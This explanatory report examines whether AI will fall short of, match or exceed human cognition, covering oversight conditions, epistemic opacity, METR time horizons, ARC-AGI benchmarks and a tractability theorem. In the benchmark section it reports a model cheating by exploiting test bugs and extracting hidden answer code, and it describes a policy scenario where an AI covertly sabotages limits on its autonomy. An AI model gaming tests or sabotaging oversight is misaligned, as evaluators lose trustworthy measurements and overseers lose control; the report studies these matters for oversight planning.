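# Will AI stay below, match or pass human cognition? Forecasting the outcome and planning oversight for each

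## Three long-run outcomes and what an overseer needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can translate letters, write software and read medical scans, all of which once required human thought. They do some of these tasks better than any person and others worse than most people, and researchers disagree about where their ability will settle in the long run. The answer matters for oversight, which means monitoring an AI system, judging its work and being able to correct or stop it. How a supervisor can do this depends partly on whether they know more or less than the system.

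Three outcomes cover most of the possibilities. Under **shortfall**, AI keeps doing worse than people on an important part of cognition. For example, an assistant drafts a tenant's noise complaint in seconds, but a human mediator is still better at settling the quarrel between the neighbours. Under **parity**, individual AI systems level off near the ability of capable people. A program prepares a tax return about as well as a good accountant, and a second accountant can find its mistakes. Under the outcome **beyond human checking**, AI produces results or reasoning that people cannot follow or verify without help. Suppose an AI recommends that a doctor give a healthy forty-year-old a combination of drugs that should prevent dementia at eighty. The doctor cannot follow the argument, no trial has tested the combination, and the result will not be visible for forty years.

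All of these examples could be true in the same year, because AI ability is uneven across tasks (researchers call this jaggedness). It therefore makes more sense to ask about the outcome for a particular task than for AI as a whole. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to avoid a single ladder of intelligence. It places cells, brains, machines and human–AI pairs in spaces with several dimensions, and finds clusters of existing systems with large empty regions between them. The space for organisms without neurons, for example, has dimensions for spatial, computational and developmental complexity. Positions there are only relative, so this approach cannot measure how far a given machine is from a person.

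### Official scenarios and definitions

Governments have begun to plan around a similar division. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which civil servants use to test policies, groups five scenarios into three technological trajectories.

| AI ability by 2030 | Scenarios | How people check AI in these scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Workers look in on AI agents periodically and intervene from time to time |
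| Level with most people at most cognitive tasks, and ahead in certain domains | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Developers can partly verify the systems' reasoning; people review most work in Augmented Growth, but override AI less and less in Transformation Economy |
| Ahead of experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | The leading system's reasoning is too opaque to verify, and people almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand |

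These trajectories resemble the outcomes of shortfall, parity and beyond human checking, but they run only to 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for them, and being in the middle does not make a trajectory the most likely. A slowdown by 2030 would not establish a lasting shortfall, because the outlook for Slow Burn allows for a later breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared.

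The trajectories also sort futures by AI performance, which is only part of what an overseer cares about. Even in Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and writes nearly all code, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and value judgements. In that world, some offices in a government department would have the ordinary job of correcting a weaker assistant, but its software teams would have the much harder job of overseeing AI that outperforms experts.

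Writers use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) loosely, so this section uses the definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). An AGI is about as intelligent as a single human, meaning it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

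The comparison with groups of experts must specify their tools, because people become more capable as their tools improve. A group with unlimited technology could, in principle, build an ASI and let it do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the experts to the technology and textbooks of 2010. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years under that limit. That is hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, and the ASI should also finish perhaps ten times faster. A system that matches experts in every area but doesn't surpass them falls between the two definitions.

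AGI in this sense is a milestone close to parity, but parity also includes the claim that progress stops near that milestone. ASI is less close to the "beyond human checking" outcome than it seems, because ASI is defined by how well a system performs, which leaves open whether people can check what it produces.

### Who performs better, and who can check

How well an AI performs and how easily humans can check its results are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A chess engine on a phone can beat the world champion, yet a child who knows the rules can see who won.

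Following the engine's reasons is harder. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) points out that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine prefers one move to another, and that players trust the move because the engine wins. A record of victories can stand in for understanding in chess because a game ends within hours and the rules settle the result. The paper raises the concern that AI might supply scientific theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can comprehend. Scientists could still test such a theory by experiment, and so refute it if it is wrong, but they would lose the understanding that helps them spot errors and connect one field with another. The dementia drugs are harder to check than such a theory because the doctor has neither an argument to follow nor a result to look at.

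Even a system that is weaker than people can be uncheckable, for example because records of its work are missing. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) describes research agents, which are language models that use tools to work through many steps. An agent's final result may depend on random generation, retrieved documents, tool calls and messages between agents, and the intermediate states are rarely saved in a form that anyone can inspect. This makes it hard for a reader to tell which source supports which claim, or which component introduced an error.

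Volume is the other cause. If an assistant writes 1,000 reports a day, and any competent reviewer could find the mistakes in each within ten minutes, checking them all takes about 167 hours, a full eight-hour day for 21 reviewers. Unless someone pays for those reviewers, some reports will go unchecked. So supervising AI may become hard even if it remains below people at the task.

### Epistemic opacity

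Philosophers of computing discussed this problem well before the current generation of AI. Most of the later literature starts from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether one is justified in believing the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

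The weaker kind of opacity depends on who is looking and when. A student may not see why a step in a proof holds until a year later. Training, time and better records can help with this kind, but they cannot remove essential opacity. Humphreys argued that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they involve computations too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. People then have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, which he called the "anthropocentric predicament."

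Machine learning adds another kind of opacity, because a neural network forms its own internal model during training, whereas the designers of a traditional simulation choose its equations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later called this "representational opacity". The network's internal representations may refer to unfamiliar aspects of the world that people perhaps cannot interpret. Other philosophers use a more practical standard. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites one account in which the difficulty is that humans cannot follow the computations, in training or in use, within a reasonable time.

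Researchers disagree about where the opacity comes from, and the answer affects how to address it. Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) objects that the usual accounts blame the person's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. If he is right, hiring more capable overseers will not help in such cases, and any remedy has to come from changing the system.

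Opacity alone does not make a result untrustworthy, but philosophers disagree about what justifies trusting an opaque one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) sets out the main positions. Claus Beisbart holds that we may reasonably trust simulations as we trust our senses or the testimony of others, on the assumption that they work. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that an instrument is not trustworthy just because the people and the mathematics behind it are. We trust a mathematician because of that person's proven ability, not because the rules of mathematics are sound, and a simulation likewise has to prove reliable before we trust it.

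For oversight, the reply seems stronger because it requires evidence about the particular system. Nobody can follow a weather simulation step by step, but we can compare its forecast with the next day's weather. This kind of test needs observations, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that observable data are sparse in most cases where scientists run simulations. Humans can no longer check a task when the process is opaque and they have no independent test of the result.

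### Four conditions for effective oversight

Checking is only part of a supervisor's job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They identify four conditions a person needs to do that, and count an overseer as effective if and only if all four hold.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
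- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what an intervention would bring about.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it simply because the job is so dull that attention wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer of an admissions system who is racist could use the power to override in order to add unfairness.

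Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. So an official who signs off decisions without adequate knowledge of them is a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

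The three outcomes make different conditions hard to meet. Epistemic access is easiest if AI stays below human cognition. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. People who are better than the system at a task have a good chance of meeting the second requirement. The danger is that boredom, exhaustion and the amount of work will weaken their self-control. Time pressure can also damage epistemic access if a warning leaves the overseer only seconds to react.

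Parity makes it harder for overseers to stay attentive, because the system is usually right. Sterz and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself, which is especially likely when a system is reliable. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the result can be "learned carelessness", which they interpret as a failure of self-control or a drift in intentions. Better job design may help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's work and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy. Causal power may also weaken from disuse under parity, as in the Transformation Economy scenario, where people keep the final say on strategy but exercise it less and less.

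When AI output is beyond human checking, the overseer loses epistemic access first, and this weakens the other conditions. The stop button still works, but the overseer has no good grounds for deciding whether to press it. Intentions may suffer next. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override, and expect to have no good explanation for it, may let the output stand. In the Take-Off scenario, the overseer also loses causal power, because the leading system covertly sabotages developments that could limit its autonomy. The scenario is an exercise for testing policies and provides no evidence that such a system will exist.

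However, an overseer can have epistemic access without following every step. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unaware of some aspects of the situation if he or she knows enough to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues likewise include "systemic" oversight, in which developers monitor a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A hospital might therefore supervise an opaque diagnostic tool through its error rate over thousands of patients, but this method would not work for advice whose results take forty years to appear.

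### Why forecasting has the same problem

People design the tests used to score forecasts about AI and check the marking, so the evidence is best for tasks that people find easy to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. The Government Office for Science drew on these measurements but cautions that they are informative about structured, verifiable work and do not directly measure broader, messier work. A forecaster who extends the trend in these measurements to negotiation or long-term policy is assuming that it also holds there.

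At the top of the scale, the graders' own ability limits what scores can measure. Suppose a panel of scientists grades research proposals, and an AI system writes one whose merit the panel cannot recognise. The panel may mark it down or give it the same grade as the best human proposal. Scores would then level off near human level even if the system's ability kept rising, and it would appear only to have matched humans. The panel could also make the opposite error and give a high grade to a persuasive but mistaken proposal.

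A related difficulty is that the definition of ASI can't be tested directly. Nobody is going to assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years and restrict them to the technology of 2010, so a forecast that ASI will arrive by a certain date can only be scored using substitute measures. Two forecasters who give the same probability may have different measures in mind and could disagree afterwards about which of them was right.

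## Choosing a human standard and placing today's systems against it

People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level at a task may have different human baselines in mind. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. Whoever sets one has to decide which people to test, on which tasks, and with how much time and which tools. They also have to decide how often the AI must succeed and what supporting software it can use. Changing any of these decisions can move the same model from below human level to above it.

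### Which people

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made up of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the average human score as 60%, but at least two people solved each puzzle in two attempts or fewer. A system that scores 80% would therefore beat the average test-taker but still fail puzzles that some ordinary people can solve.

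Both figures depend on how one counts. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 members of the public succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, including attempts at many puzzles that the designers later dropped. On the final set, they succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% when results are aggregated by puzzle. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two testers had solved, which partly explains why people as a group have a perfect record.

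That record also pools the efforts of several people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had an average of nine or ten people try each puzzle, and no single person had to solve them all. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online participants, although the average participant did far worse. For a fair comparison with the best of ten people, ten different AI systems would try each puzzle and the best answer would count.

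For skilled work, the general public is too easy a standard. A program that reads chest scans better than 99% of the population may still be worse than every radiologist, because far fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. To measure general cognition, however, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recommends experts where a skill affects safety or the economy, such as coding ability when the concern is cyberattacks. Genewein and colleagues use the highest of these standards, comparing superintelligence with large organisations of people.

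An overseer choosing a human standard should usually start with the people who will supervise the AI. If a hospital plans to have junior doctors check an AI's diagnoses, comparing the AI with senior consultants will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

### Tasks, time and tools

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time skilled people take to do a task as its human standard. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times from them, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

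The professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long someone would need in their normal job. A two-hour horizon is therefore less impressive when compared with staff who know the code well.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

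Even within software, the mix of tasks changes the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success on METR's older set of tasks, and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, so a difference of this size between two models may mean very little.

Time limits affect people's scores as well. The ARC-AGI-2 testers worked in 90-minute sessions. They earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to abandon a hard puzzle and try the next. Their median time per attempt was 2.3 minutes. They would presumably have solved more than 62% given an afternoon for each puzzle.

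A language model's nearest equivalent of thinking time is its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without it on 43 benchmarks, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. METR's horizons for recent models run to hours, but METR uses different tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the written reasoning helps.

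Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions, response format and external tools. This is fair as a test of cognition, but it may not match the workplace, where the human supervisor will have a search engine and the AI will have a code interpreter. An organisation that wants to know which will do better at work should test both with the tools they will have there.

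### How often the system must succeed

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human working time. The curve has a simple form when written as odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a task takes people, b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success.

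In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about 14. These two values give b ≈ 0.53. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 14 minutes and the 99% horizon about nine seconds. The nine-second figure should not be taken literally, and METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks would distort them. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, after which this model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours.

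A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who could identify the first group in advance could delegate those tasks with little risk, but identifying them is often difficult.

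The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

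| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6's horizon is close to seven working weeks.

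METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals in software and research.

How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who will use the model's code should count a cheat as a failure, since the code does not do what they asked for. Someone who worries about what the model is capable of should be more careful about doing so, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the problem without cheating.

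### The software around the model

A harness is the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Its effect is especially clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the player, human or AI, must explore each game, infer its rules and find a strategy.

An agent can earn a perfect score by completing every level in the same number of actions as the human baseline, even if fewer would have been enough. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. *Schema* (2026) explains that an agent earns credit for the levels it completes, with more weight on later levels, and that the penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes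 twice as many actions gets only a quarter of the credit for that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The model scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard result.

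OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

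People who compare models can easily mix up the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that TNW published it too. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

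Whether 62.7% is above or below human level again depends on which people are the standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That low figure is plausible because about half of the people who complete a level use more actions than the median, and people who get stuck earn no credit for unfinished levels. By this estimate, Astra's 62.7% would be above the average tester's score but well below that of a player who always matches the baseline. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games.

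In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. But it cost much more than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, so the price difference may not last.

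ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and now reports both results. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a model on its own is less and less like what people use. This seems right for supervision, but it means that an organisation that turns on a memory feature may no longer be overseeing the system it tested last month.

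### Broader scales

Several groups have tried to rate AI across the whole of human cognition, so that nobody has to rely on a single test.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine five-level scales, which cover abilities such as language, problem solving, social interaction and vision. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Where no good test exists, the ratings rely on expert judgement. The ratings date from November 2024 and place the best systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale. AI has improved greatly since then, so they are now mainly useful as a starting point. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a level 3 on one scale is hard to compare with a level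 3 on another.

A Google team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a different scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, or the range of tasks it can do. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). According to *AGI Defined*, the team considered the large models of 2023 "emerging AGI". In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues say that a system's lowest general level of ability determines its level of AGI, even if it does much better at some tasks.

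*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead adds up scores for ten abilities, each worth 10%, and compares the total with that of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with a particular weakness in storing long-term memories. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90% by this method but stay at the bottom of the Google scale, which rates a system by its weakest ability.

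Burnell and colleagues argue that existing measures of progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty. They have not yet rated any real system this way, and they find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

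So no broad scale gives an up-to-date rating of the systems of late 2026. A profile of separate abilities is the most useful of these approaches for an overseer, because a single total score can hide the weakness that matters for the job.

### Jaggedness and the human ruler

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why good average performance can mislead users. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident, wrong answer to a question that looks almost the same. Users can't easily predict where the errors will be.

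Morris and colleagues suggest a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (score − human average) / human standard deviation

Each z-score is capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. It is zero for a model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below.

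The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning test, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. The newer model's performance was more even mainly because its visual reasoning had improved.

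But the contest figures come from strong mathematics students, while the ARC-AGI-1 average of 64.2% comes from online participants. If the mathematics comparison also used the general public, both models would probably reach the cap of 3. Their indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, so the older model would look a third more jagged without having changed.

This supports the view that jaggedness is partly an artefact of measuring AI against people. Morris and colleagues call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People's abilities are uneven too, but we notice the unevenness in AI because its strengths and weaknesses are unlike ours. Measured against a pocket calculator, humans would look very jagged, since they can recognise a friend in a crowd but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers.

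The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in her Yale Review article *Jagged Intelligence* that AI's unhumanlike failures have not gone away as the systems have improved. For people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but this is much less true of AI. She cites a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. One question about how many kiwis Oliver had picked, for example, mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Several models did much worse on these problems than on the originals.

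Comparing the model with humans can't explain this kind of failure. The original and altered problems need the same arithmetic, so the model is falling short of its own performance, not a human's. Go programs that beat champions similarly have weaknesses that ordinary players can learn to exploit.

Mitchell's evidence is weaker on whether the failures will persist. The Apple results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and some weaknesses that looked deep have since proved shallow. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The harness was partly responsible, and the model's successor did far better within weeks. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but accept that it may be limited to the present stage of AI. It makes sense for overseers to repeat such tests on each new model,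 using reworded versions of the questions that matter in their own work.

### How measurement fails

The most visible failure is saturation, when scores come so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate good systems from better ones. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, the hardest tier of which is at research level. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% in September 2026. A score this high doesn't show how much harder a problem the model could solve. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also had to correct the test itself, publishing an edition in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems.

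ARC-AGI-1 reached its limit with people as well. Chollet and colleagues say the most able people could solve over 97% of its tasks without much effort, so its scores could not be used to distinguish between levels of high ability.

Contamination inflates a model's test scores when its training data include the test questions or close copies of them. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Keeping the questions secret only partly protects a test. Competitors in four ARC-AGI-1 contests received an estimated 10,000 scores from the same 100 hidden tasks, and Chollet and colleagues warn that each score may have leaked a little information about the tasks. They also found that entrants to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by having computers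 search through huge numbers of possible programs, which takes computing power but little of the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

The main problem in measuring the strongest software agents is a shortage of long tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and added this warning when it published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. The shortage also explains why the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol became so wide when METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several informative long tasks. More long tasks would help, but each takes a paid professional days to complete, and METR needs several successful attempts per task for a good average.

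A subtler bias comes from the way researchers choose new benchmarks. The designers of the ARC-AGI series choose problems that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and when AI masters one version, they build another around what it still can't do. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means the newest benchmarks tend to show AI falling short of people even if the gap is closing. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, so a reader who had seen only the first result would have been misled within months.

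### Where systems stand

The table below shows recent results by domain, as of early October 2026. The verdicts apply only to the tasks and conditions tested. AI is strongest where a program can check the answer, which is also where testing is cheapest. The evidence in the last two rows is too thin to say with much confidence whether AI falls short of humans or matches them.

| Domain | Recent result | Human standard | Where AI stands |
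|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics with checkable answers | GPT-6 Astra: 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI | Problems at research level; no standard human score | At the limit of the test |
| Grid puzzles | GPT-6 Astra: 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to OpenAI | Average of 64% among online participants; over 97% for the most able people | Well above typical people and about level with the best |
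| Unfamiliar puzzle games | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize | Median player who completed each level | Ahead of typical players with its own memory features; mixed without them |
| Self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6; no robust value for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR | Skilled professionals new to the project | Completes many day-long tasks, but unreliably |
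| Questions answered without written reasoning | 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, in *Think Fast* | Typical time people take | Limited to short problems |
| Messy work that a person must judge as a whole | Performance drops substantially compared with automatic scoring, according to METR | No agreed baseline | Weaker than the software horizons suggest; size of gap unclear |
| Social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition | Large gaps in the available tests, according to Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults (proposed) | Unknown |

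## Weighing the case that AI will stay below human cognition

People who expect the weaknesses of today's AI systems to last make several claims that are easy to confuse. The broadest is that AI will never match people by any method. A more limited claim is that the current method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, will never do it, although another method might. Other critics accept that AI may match what people produce but deny that it will understand what it is doing.

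Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known arguments about language models by the kind of limit they propose. Some sceptics think no computer could do what people do, and others think a computer could do it but would take impossibly long. He finds that surprisingly many of the arguments reduce to the narrower claim that models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Most of these arguments are informal, and the main exception is a theorem from 2024.

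### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows with the square of the size, a problem with 100 items takes four times as long as one with 50. If the time doubles with every extra item, it takes about a million billion times as long.

The class P contains the tractable problems, and NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where finding a solution may take many attempts but checking one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

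NP-hardness only rules out a method that is fast in every case. Many cases are easy, and an approximate answer is often good enough. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, argues that AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP, without breaking encryption.

### The theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create such an AI from examples of human behaviour. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The authors also assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist.

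Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples come from a distribution D, and describing a situation takes at most n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a memory limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

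This means that in a randomly chosen situation, the program's chance of doing something human-like must beat blind guessing by a margin ε(n). The standard is very low. If there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show any of four, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If n is 100 and d is 2, a success rate of 25.01% is enough. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can also be small, as long as it follows the same rule.

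This task is called AI-by-Learning, and the proof that it is intractable links it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. There, each example is a string x of n bits with a one-bit answer y. Either some fast program of size k or less always predicts y correctly, or no program of that size, however slow, does appreciably better than a coin toss. The problem is to work out which is true. Although the two possibilities are far apart, deciding between them is intractable, which the proof derives from a result by Hirahara (2022) in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

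The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone with a Perfect-vs-Chance problem could treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, run her method several times with K = k, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best of them clearly beats 50%, a perfect program exists, and if none does, almost certainly no good program exists. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly with only a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Their assumption, NP ⊄ BPP, is unproven and slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but if it is true, Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

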